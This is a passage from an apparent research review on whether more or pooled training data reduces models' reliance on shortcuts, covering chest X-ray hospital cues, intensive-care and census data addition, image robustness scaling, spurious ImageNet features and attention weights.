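The models had enough information to use the shortcut. The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital from an 8 by 8 pixel patch at the centre of the X-ray, and it could tell MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest 99.6% of the time. Even networks trained only to detect disease had learned internal features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals they had never seen. The same features predicted disease with only 70 to 80% accuracy. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*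 (2025), a different network trained on the same four collections also identified the source of an image almost perfectly.

This is some of the best evidence for the strong form of the sceptical claim, because it uses real data of the kind developers would add and the errors follow the pattern a shortcut would produce. But most of the models were poor to begin with. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was about 16%, so many of the comparisons are between two models that are far too inaccurate for clinical use.

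### Why an enlarged heart is different from pneumonia

The results varied a lot by disease. Adding a hospital improved worst-group accuracy almost every time for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but for pneumonia, it rarely helped and often caused large drops. The strength of the correlation between hospital and disease can't explain this difference, because the correlation is stronger for cardiomegaly than for pneumonia. Cardiomegaly appears in 17.05% of MIMIC images and 2.51% of NIH images, which is about an eightfold difference in odds.

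Compton and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how easy the disease is to see. Cardiomegaly was easier for the models to predict, with a median worst-group accuracy of about 36%. If the image gives a fairly clear answer, knowing the hospital adds little, but it helps more when a model can barely detect the disease, as with pneumonia. The bird program behaved the same way when the bill and feet together outweighed the scenery. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation and note that hospitals may also label a disease differently.

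For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had a lower rate of the disease than the original one. A simple statistical model that used only the disease and the ratio of the two rates made predictions that correlated with the actual changes at 0.57. A developer could calculate these predictions before training anything, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

### Why balancing the data didn't always help

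If unequal disease rates create the shortcut, one remedy is to make them equal. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. To raise NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's 6.82%, a developer would have to discard about four-fifths of NIH's 113,000 images, leaving about 21,700.

In the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, the balanced pool did better than the unbalanced one 45 times. But it also did better than training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45, so in the other 12 the developer would still have been better off without the second source. Balancing also made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where ordinary pooling had helped. The table shows how often adding each collection lowered worst-group accuracy compared with training on one hospital.

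| Added collection | Fell without balancing | Fell with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| NIH | 59% | 22% |

Balancing did worse than not balancing in 27% of tasks, partly because it left fewer images to train on. When the researchers held the size of the training set fixed, that share fell to 16%.

Earlier theory suggests another reason. Balancing makes disease and hospital independent across the whole dataset, but they can still be linked among images that look alike. Suppose that either pneumonia or an old scanner can make an X-ray hazy. Among hazy images, evidence of the old scanner makes pneumonia less likely, because the scanner already explains the haze. Clues about the hospital can therefore still help the model predict pneumonia. According to the theory, balancing can fail when the image doesn't fully reveal which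 hospital it came from. That matches the results for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where balancing failed most often and the models' features identified the hospital least accurately (93% of the time, compared with 99%).

### When a new source pulls the data away from its target

Data from a new source can do harm even if the model never learns to identify each record's source. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) start with the distance, δ, between the training data and the data on which the model will be used. This distance is zero when the two distributions match. Developers typically use up the closest source first and then turn to others, so δ can grow along with the dataset.

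Suppose a model will be used at a hospital where 10% of intensive-care patients die. The developer has 1,000 records from that hospital and adds records from another, where 2% die. If death is the only variable, one of the distances the theory covers is the difference between the two death rates.

| Records in the pool | From the second hospital | Death rate in the pool | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
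| 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 0 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 6% | 4 points |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 4% | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2.8% | 7.2 points |

In this case, the pool's distance is the weighted average of its sources' distances. In general it can be smaller, because sources may differ from the target in opposite directions. If the target death rate is 10%, two hospitals of equal size with rates of 5% and 15% are each five points off, but their combined rate is exactly 10%. Shen and colleagues therefore prove that a new source increases δ if its distance from the target exceeds the enlarged pool's distance by a margin that allows for such cancelling.

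The theory connects δ only to an upper limit on the error, so a larger δ doesn't have to mean more errors. The researchers used a toy problem to show the error itself rising. Ten training points follow the curve sin(x), the next 90 follow −sin(x), and the test uses only sin(x). At any x, the prediction with the least squared error on the training data is the average of the two curves, weighted by their shares of the data. With ten points from each, the curves cancel and the model predicts zero everywhere, for an average squared error of 0.5 on the test. With all 100 points, it predicts −0.8 sin(x), and the test error rises to 1.62.

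### Intensive-care and census records

For a test on real data, Shen and colleagues used eICU, a database of 200,859 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. They chose 12 large hospitals and took 1,500 stays from each for training and 400 for testing. They trained logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of the measurements), boosted decision trees and a recurrent neural network to predict which patients would die. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

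For logistic regression, adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The 0.01 drop could easily be noise. Death rates at most of these hospitals were between 5 and 10%, so a test set of 400 patients contains only 20 to 40 deaths.

The clearest losses came from a second dataset, of census records used to predict people's income level. The researchers began with 4,000 people from South Dakota and then added 12,000 from California. On a South Dakota test set, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points for logistic regression and 2.7 for a neural network. Logistic regression's accuracy also fell by 3.5 points for the racial group it predicted least accurately. One of the five methods, a type of boosted tree called XGBoost, showed no significant drop. These results support the strong form of the claim for a developer who cares only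 about South Dakota, but they don't show that the models relied on an insignificant feature. Income may depend on age, education and work in different ways in the two states.

### Choosing which source to add

A developer who wants to try every combination of sources soon has too many models to train. Shen and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation. They train a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's, and use its average score on the candidate's records as the distance between the two. The score is about 0.5 or lower if the classifier can't tell the records apart, and approaches 1 if it separates them easily. This works with very few records, since scores computed from 50 had a correlation of 0.955 with scores computed from 2,000.

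When the researchers trained a model at one hospital and tested it at another, the distance had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC. This correlation is statistically significant but weak, and explains only about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with the change.

Even so, the test led to reasonable choices. At hospital 199, a logistic regression trained on local data scored 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the score to 0.855, while adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals left the score at 0.842. For the recurrent network at hospital 443, even data from the three most distant hospitals helped slightly.

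Worst-group accuracy was much less predictable. Adding the three closest hospitals raised it from 58.3% to 83.3% at hospital 443, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199, where the AUC had improved. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples, but the drop still means that their method gives developers little protection for minority groups.

Others have since studied the same decision. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) covers the case where a developer must choose between sources before knowing any patient outcomes. *dashi* (2026), a software library for detecting distribution shift, recommends checking how much the sources overlap before pooling them, then validating the model on each source separately.

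### When new data weakens a useful cue

In the X-ray study, pooling data created a shortcut. New data can also break a shortcut that the model already relies on, which may lower accuracy. *When More Data Hurts* (Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in digital assistants, whose developers keep adding commands and retraining the system on all the data collected so far.

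The researchers gave a model a small, fixed number of examples of a new command and increased the rest of the training data. In one task, the model sorted requests into 68 types. It had 30 examples of the new type, while the full training set grew from 750 to 18,000 examples. In the other, the model translated requests about calendars and contacts into short programs. It had 100 examples of a new function, while the full training set grew from 5,000 to nearly 120,000. The researchers tested five new commands in each task. Overall accuracy rose steadily as the data grew, but accuracy on the new request types mostly fell. Accuracy on the new functions fluctuated and often ended lower than it started.

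The new command's shrinking share of the data does not fully explain the decline in accuracy. The team duplicated the new examples to keep their share constant, which in the first task meant turning 30 examples into 600 when the total reached 15,000. They also tried a training method that focuses on whichever group the model does worst on. Both methods sometimes raised accuracy, but in most cases it still declined as the dataset grew.

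Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a further cause, which they call source signal dilution. Most examples of a command contain one of a few trigger words. For a command that looks up somebody's manager, these are "boss", "manager" and "supervisor". The strength of the signal is the percentage of training sentences with a trigger word that call for the command. Dilution is the fall in this percentage as the dataset grows. In a small dataset, every sentence with "manager" might call for the command, but a larger one also includes requests such as "Add my manager's wife", which call for something else. If all 100 examples of the command contain a trigger word, adding 67 such requests lowers the signal from 100% to 60%.

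The researchers tested whether dilution caused the decline by replacing the competing sentences with others that contained no trigger words. The new command's share of the data stayed the same, but the added sentences no longer weakened its signal. In most cases, the decline shrank or disappeared, and for several commands accuracy rose as the dataset grew. The same happened with an older type of network, so the effect isn't limited to one design.

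The repair lowered accuracy, sometimes substantially, on test sentences that contained a trigger word but called for a different command, because the researchers had removed exactly the examples from which the model could learn the difference. The model trained on the small dataset had treated "manager" as almost enough on its own to indicate the new command. The larger dataset correctly showed that it wasn't, but 100 examples were too few for the model to learn the full rule. More data made the new command less reliable here because the extra sentences discouraged a shortcut, which is nearly the reverse of the cause that sceptics describe.

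### Newer evidence from pathology and robotics

Much of the recent work on differences between hospitals concerns pathology foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on huge collections of tissue images and then adapt to particular diagnoses. All ten models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on these models confused one cancer with another, the researchers traced the errors to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

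Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how much this matters for diagnosis. Using slides from two hospitals at a time, they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data while keeping the number of training slides fixed. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and diagnosis are independent and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one hospital. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were always independent (V = 0).

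Accuracy fell across six foundation models and four sets of skin, breast and lung slides as the link grew stronger, though CONCH and KEEP lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer sets. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals, lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations, perhaps because it also removed useful information.

This is good evidence that pretraining on a huge collection doesn't stop a model from later using the hospital as a shortcut. But the links were strong. The lowest level above zero was 0.25, while pneumonia in the pooled MIMIC and NIH images works out at about 0.12. The number of slides was also fixed, so the experiment can't show whether adding more would have made up for the harm.

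A smaller experiment, in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), did vary the quantity of added data. Researchers built a set of tissue images in which traces of one hospital appeared in 90% of the 100 positive examples and 10% of the negative ones. As they added more negatives, the average accuracy across groups rose, then fell once negatives greatly outnumbered positives. *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a direct follow-up to *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied the task of outlining structures in medical images. It added images from one collection to another in steps, and performance peaked where the two were most alike.

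Robots have the same problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separate datasets and contains more than a million recorded robot episodes. When the researchers told three such models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation, all three went to pick up a Coke instead. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different datasets, and the models seem to have relied on what the scene looked like and ignored the instruction.

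Xing and colleagues also worked out how strong such a correlation should be. Suppose two datasets share no camera angles and no object positions, and within each the two vary independently. After pooling, the correlation between angle and position, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of angles and positions within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits (four equally likely options count as 2 bits). If each dataset has a single angle and a single position, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With four of each, C is 8 and the correlation is 0.33, and with 16 of each it is 0.2. However, the camera angle still reveals which dataset an episode came from in all three cases, so more variety makes the shortcut weaker without removing it. Overlap between the datasets can remove it, but they have to match in proportion. MIMIC and NIH both contain sick and healthy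 patients, and pooling them still creates a correlation because the proportions differ.

### Where pooling helped

Pooling looks better when the model will serve all the places that supplied the data. Compton and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues (2018), in which training on data from two hospitals improved average accuracy and AUC for patients from both. In the census experiment, logistic regression also improved on a test set drawn from all the sources, from 76.8% to 78.4% as the training set grew from 4,000 to 16,000 people, even though the added Californians had made its predictions worse for South Dakota.

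The order in which developers add data also affects how accuracy changes as the dataset grows. When Shen and colleagues mixed data on South Dakotans and Californians in a fixed ratio from the start, accuracy on South Dakota rose steadily with the size of the dataset. A developer would see no sign of a problem, although a smaller dataset of South Dakotans alone could have produced a more accurate model.

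Pathology provides some evidence that scale also helps. Kömen and colleagues compared 20 foundation models using PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 34 medical centres, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that robustness to differences between hospitals had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. The models also differed in other ways, so the amount of data may not fully explain this correlation. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust.

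## Do image models trained on more data hold up better when conditions change?

Image models trained on more data usually hold up better when the pictures change, but ten times as much data improves results by only a few percentage points. The gain depends heavily on what the new pictures show. Public image models are useful for studying this because their training sets range from about a million pictures to more than 20 billion.

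### Thirty-six models and six kinds of altered picture

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing models across that range. The researchers altered ImageNet's test photographs, which a model has to sort into 1,000 categories. They randomly shifted the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, laid semi-transparent circles or polygons over the picture, as in CAPTCHA puzzles, or cut out the object and pasted it onto a black or patterned background. They also used two existing test sets: ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, and ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, sketches or embroidery.

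The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of the pictures a model first got right that it gets wrong after the change. If a model recognises 800 of 1,000 original pictures and then fails on the changed versions of 200 of those 800, the rate is 25%. ImageNet-R has no matching originals, so the researchers estimated its rate from the drop in accuracy. Despite the word "attack", they didn't use a model's inner workings to find its weak points.

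Averaged over the six categories, the rate followed this line:

rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives about 36% for 1.2 million images (logarithm 6.08) and about 23% for 22 billion (logarithm 10.34), so an 18,000-fold increase in data removes about 13 points. If the line continued, halving the remaining 23% would take roughly another 4,000 times as much data.

### How much of the gain comes from the data

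Model size seems to matter much more. When the researchers fitted the rate to the number of parameters instead, it fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase. But developers tend to train larger models on larger collections, and across these 36 models the two sizes have a correlation of 0.59. A fit on data alone therefore credits the data with some of the benefit of model size. To separate the two, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once:

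rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

With model size held fixed, a tenfold increase in data removes less than half a point instead of 3.16, and the 18,000-fold increase removes 2 points instead of 13. In this formula, the other 2.7 points per tenfold increase correspond to having about 1.6 times as many parameters, which is roughly how much larger these models get, on average, with each tenfold increase in data.

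Comparisons between models with the same design suggest that data matters more than that reading implies. Zimmerli and colleagues found that a given version of CLIP, which learns by matching web images to their captions, almost always did better when trained on more data. They give detailed results for one such pair, and for a pair of BEiTv2 models trained on smaller and larger versions of ImageNet. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

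| Model design | Training images | Attack success rate | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14, MetaCLIP data | 400 million → 2.5 billion | 27.1% → 24.3% | 3.5 points |
| BEiTv2 Base | 1.2 million → 14 million | 25.4% → 20.1% | 5.0 points |

These effects are far larger than the joint fit implies. Neither pair isolates the amount of data perfectly, since the bigger version of ImageNet also has many more categories, but the models within each pair are nearly the same size, so the comparison doesn't rely on a formula to adjust for size.

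The joint fit probably understates the effect of data because the largest collections come from the web, and models trained on web images do worse than others trained on the same number of images. When the researchers fitted web and other collections separately, the rate fell by 4.4 points per tenfold increase in images in both groups, but it was about 7 points higher for web images at any given collection size. The separate fits don't account for model size, so they must overstate the effect of data somewhat. A few points per tenfold increase is a reasonable estimate, and 36 models that differ in so many ways can't narrow it much further.

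The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on only 142 million carefully selected images. The joint formula predicts about 20% for a model of its size with that much data. Two SigLIP models came close to DINOv2-G, but their training collection was 155 times as large. DINOv2 also learns by a different method, without labels or captions, so its low rate can't be due entirely to its data.

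More data also helped much more with some changes than with others. The attack success rate fell steeply with more data on ImageNet-R's paintings and sketches, but only moderately on ImageNet-C's noise and blur. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that a huge web collection contains a lot of art, whereas few collections, large or small, contain photographs corrupted in these ways. In the BEiTv2 pair, the failure rate for objects pasted onto one kind of patterned background fell from 61.1% to 23.9% with more data, but the rate on a plain black background rose slightly, from 9.8% to 10.8%. In the CLIP pair, the model trained on more data did better on 22 of the 24 alterations and worse on two of the masks made of hexagons.

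In a small test, the models still did worse than people. Six volunteers sorted masked pictures into ten categories and averaged above 93% even under the heaviest mask. A standard ResNet-50, an older and widely used network, fell from 99.9% to 26.2%. The researchers then trained a copy of it for three more passes through ImageNet with half of the pictures masked, and it reached 87.2%, slightly above a mid-sized DINOv2 model. The improvement carried over to masks with other shapes but not to masks in unfamiliar colours.

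These findings all come from a workshop paper that compares models other people had trained, often on poorly documented data. It is good evidence that models trained on more data tend to be more robust, but much weaker evidence about how much of that robustness the extra data causes.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

A model that gets better at ordinary pictures generally gets better at unusual ones too. To find out whether it has become more robust or simply more accurate, researchers use a measure called effective robustness. They plot many ordinary models, with accuracy on the standard test along one axis and accuracy on the changed test along the other, and fit a line through them. Then

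effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy the line predicts

ImageNetV2, for example, recreates the ImageNet test with newly collected photographs. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on it, so a model that scores 75% on the original test would score about 63%. CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so one that scores 75% on the original would score about 69%. Its effective robustness would be about 6 points, the difference between 69% and 63%.

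OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet contains, so size was an obvious explanation for this advantage. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered it along with four others: the variety of the images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the mathematical objective. They ruled out size based on earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, who had trained models on random subsets of a single collection. Models trained on smaller subsets were less accurate but stayed on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under changed conditions.

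More data does help under distribution shift, because moving up the line raises accuracy on both tests. Suppose, with made-up figures, that more data takes a model from 60% to 75% on ImageNet and from 47% to 63% on ImageNetV2. The model now gets 16 more pictures in every hundred right on the changed test, but if both results lie on the line, its effective robustness is zero before and after. Extra data of the same kind doesn't lift the model above the line. The extra data helps a developer who wants fewer errors, but one who needs accuracy in use to match accuracy in testing still has a 12-point gap.

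To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust than the other. After similar tests of other possible explanations, they concluded that CLIP's advantage comes almost entirely from its more varied images. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers use a varied collection without paying people to label it.

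Scale could still matter a good deal under this explanation. Random subsets keep the mix of pictures constant, but collecting 400 million images in practice changes the mix. One of the Fang experiments also suggests that discarding data too freely can reduce accuracy. Keeping only the images with English captions cut the collection by about a fifth, from 464,000 to 367,000. The remaining captions were cleaner, but accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5% on ImageNet and from 9.1% to 7.9% on ObjectNet, a test with household objects in unusual positions.

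### What happened when researchers combined web sources

If varied images make a model robust, combining several sources should make it even more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six collections of captioned images, four from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two from broader web crawls. They trained CLIP models on each collection, using between 5 and 15 million images, and measured effective robustness on four changed versions of ImageNet.

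No source was best on every test. The Shutterstock images gave the best results on black-and-white sketches, while the Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the source made almost no difference.

Mixing two data sources produced models that were less robust than those trained on the better source alone. Nguyen and colleagues combined 7.5 million images from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, one of the broad web collections, and the resulting models' robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source. When they changed the proportions, the results moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Models trained on all 30 million images, twice as many as any single-source model had seen, stayed on nearly the same line as the equal mix of 15 million. The larger collection could still raise accuracy along that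 line, but it couldn't restore the effective robustness that the better source provided alone.

Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave results on the same line as those of a single model trained on the mixture. A developer could therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on all the data. The researchers also proved, for a simplified classifier, that mixing dilutes the robustness of the better source.

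Mixing data sources did less harm here than in the chest X-ray experiments, because models trained on a mixture performed between those trained on each source alone. A developer who knows which source suits the conditions ahead would do better to use only that source, but one who doesn't know might prefer middling results on every test to bad results on some. The experiments were also small for the field, using 15 million images when the full LAION collection contains 5 billion.

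### Hummingbirds and their feeders

Effective robustness measures how well a model copes, but not which features it uses. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) identifies 322 incidental features, across 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that are enough on their own to trigger a category. About 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds clearly show a feeder, and several well-known models label a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in the picture. Models can also label graffiti alone as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves alone as "koala".

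They turned 100 of them into a test called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 real photographs for each feature. For hummingbirds, the test measures how well a model tells pictures of the birds from pictures that show only the feeder or flowers. The score is the AUC, the measure used in the intensive-care experiments, and a model that separates the two perfectly scores 1.

Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, which has 14 million images, helped considerably. Each pair of scores below comes from two models of the same design, and all four finished training on the standard ImageNet.

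| Model | Standard ImageNet only | Pretrained on the larger ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ConvNeXt-L's shortfall from a perfect score dropped by more than half, from 0.197 to 0.090. This is direct evidence against the strong form of the sceptical claim, because the models trained on more data relied less on insignificant features. Neuhaus and colleagues had expected an improvement because the larger ImageNet has separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a model trained on it has to learn to tell feeders from hummingbirds. The new pictures' labels may have contributed as much to the improvement as their number.

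Results for still larger collections support that explanation. Models pretrained on 2 billion captioned web images scored 0.879 and 0.912, no better than those pretrained on the 14 million labelled images. Models pretrained on 300 million images collected by Google or a billion from Instagram didn't score better either. Some categories, such as flagpoles and bookshops, remained a problem even with the larger ImageNet.

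To build the test, the researchers kept pictures that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong, so models that make the same mistakes as those four will look worse than they would on a fresh set. ConvNeXt-L's score also fell from 0.943 to 0.910 after its last stage of training, on the standard ImageNet. This suggests that training on this smaller dataset brought back some of the shortcuts.

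Something similar may explain a less encouraging result in *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025). The researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, shrank them, and pasted them onto either their own background, with the original object painted out, or another picture's background. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet with a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP and then adapted to ImageNet. The object was in the centre of the picture in every case.

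| Share of picture the object fills | Own background: ResNet-50 | Own background: CLIP-pretrained | Random background: ResNet-50 | Random background: CLIP-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 44.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 63.7% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 71.3% | 46.6% | 46.4% |

The model pretrained on web images did five to seven points better when the background matched the object, but about the same when the background was misleading. However, the two networks have different designs, and a cut-out rectangle on a strange background is an unusual image for any model. The final training on ImageNet may also have undone some of the benefit of pretraining. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during that stage.

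### When training against attacks strengthens a shortcut

Developers can also add altered copies of the pictures they already have. In adversarial training, a program searches for tiny changes to each picture that would make the current model fail, and the model then trains on the changed versions. This makes the model much harder to fool with such changes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it can also make a model rely more on the background of a picture.

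To see why, suppose a model has two inputs, a core feature and an insignificant one, that carry exactly the same signal in the training data. The model multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. An attacker who can move the inputs a straight-line distance of ε can shift the output by at most ε√(w₁² + w₂²).

A model that puts all its weight on the core feature has weights of 1 and 0, so the attacker can shift its output by ε. If the model puts 0.5 on each feature instead, the length of the weight vector is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, and the attacker can shift the output by only 0.71ε, which is 29% less. The model's predictions on unaltered data stay the same, so adversarial training favours the even split. But if the model is used where the insignificant feature has become random, half of its signal is noise.

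The result depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, the largest possible shift in the output is ε times the sum of the weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so splitting the weight across features doesn't reduce the shift. An insignificant feature can still help if it varies over a wider range than the core one. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third produces the same prediction, and the attacker can shift the output by only ε/3.

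Moayeri and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models, then tested twenty adversarially trained image networks on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds and ObjectNet. These networks relied on backgrounds more than normally trained networks did. As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger when training limited the straight-line size of the attack than when it limited the change to each feature. They also found that a spurious correlation in the training data improved resistance to attack as long as it still held in the test data.

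The experiments vary the kind of training example, not the number, so they don't show that more data does harm. But a team that trains a model on millions of pictures altered to fool it could see the model improve on every test of such attacks while getting worse at recognising objects in unusual settings, such as a duck in a car park. Zimmerli and colleagues describe an earlier study of small images in which resistance to attack rose with both data and model size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people.

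### Shape recognition in 2026

In September 2026 the journal *iScience* published a comparison between people and more than 200 image networks of many designs. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes, reduced others to a texture such as fur, and filled others with many small copies of the object so that its usual outline disappeared.

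No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions, and people consistently did better when the silhouette was the only clue. In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised a cat, while most of the networks gave answers like "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Models trained on images and text together were closer to people overall, but they lost that advantage when the task depended on overall shape. Biyu He said that current models are not fully humanlike despite training on an enormous number of photographs taken by people, a comment also reported in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* (2026).

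That supports the weak form of the sceptical claim, at least for silhouettes, since none of the collections used so far has been enough. It gives little indication of whether the gap is closing as the data grows. Texture is also a significant feature, unlike a feeder, because fur is evidence of a cat. A model that relies on fur will be right in most places where cats appear, but it will fail in fog or at dusk, when the outline may be all that is visible.

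Another study from the same year, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), measured the gap between networks and people using images in which the shape of one object carried the texture of another. When only the outer contour showed the shape, five leading networks identified it in 35% of trials, compared with 87% for people. The researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture, while the networks had to spread their probability over both. But the networks identified either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials, so the difference in instructions can't explain the whole gap.

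Models do much better on more ordinary pictures. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched or exceeded human accuracy. A comparison with children suggests that training data contributed to this progress. Temple University (2025) reports that Vlad Ayzenberg and researchers at Emory University tested preschool children against leading image models, and the children outperformed all of them except those with more visual experience than a human could ever have. Very large amounts of data can apparently make a model's recognition robust, though children achieve this with far less.

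Researchers disagree about whether more data could also get models to rely on shape rather than texture. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, argues that convolutional networks rely on texture because of how they are built, and that no amount of extra data will change this. Convolutional networks are an older family that includes ResNet-50, and the argument doesn't cover transformers, which include many of the strongest models in the comparisons above. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem more to the training images. Its models relied more on shape after training on images modelled on the way human sight develops.

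## Does more training change which parts of an input a model uses?

Researchers can find out what a model relies on by altering its inputs and watching how its answers change, but this takes a lot of work. Attention weights are quicker to obtain but are a poor guide to what a model relies on. Transformers compute these weights for every input, and software can display them as a heat map over a sentence or a picture. Because a high weight doesn't reliably mean that the model relied on that part, a developer can't reliably test the sceptical claim by adding data and seeing where the weights move.

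### How a transformer computes attention weights

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list by mixing in information from other tokens. It first computes three lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token it can use. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get a score, then divides the score by √d, where d is the length of each list. The softmax function raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

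Suppose a model is updating the last token in "The duck swims". The numbers in this example are invented. The query for "swims" and the key for "The" are both (2, 1, 0, 1), so their score is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. The keys for "duck" and "swims" give scores of 4 and 2. Each query and key has four numbers, so the model divides each score by √4 = 2. To keep the example short, each token's value is a single number.

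| Token | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| duck | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | 4.0 | 0.979 |
| swims | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.090 |

"The" gets two-thirds of the weight but supplies only 6% of the output, because its value is so small. "Duck" supplies 86%. A real transformer repeats this calculation in many parallel units, called heads, and across successive layers. By the later layers, the numbers stored at "duck" already contain information from other words, so a high weight on that position is not a weight on the word "duck" alone.

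Real language models behave much like the example. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied the tendency of these models to put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is. They counted an attention head as having such an "attention sink" if it gave the first token more than 30% of its weight on average. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, 99% of heads had one, and 91% still did when the input was random tokens. The first token's values were much smaller than those of the other tokens.

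Heads put a large share of their weight on the sink partly because softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no part of the input is useful. The researchers tested this by training a small model with an extra slot whose value they fixed at zero, so it contributed nothing. The sink moved to that slot in 73% of heads, and the model predicted text as well as it did without the slot.

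### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers had debated this several years earlier, mostly for older recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then combine the results using attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

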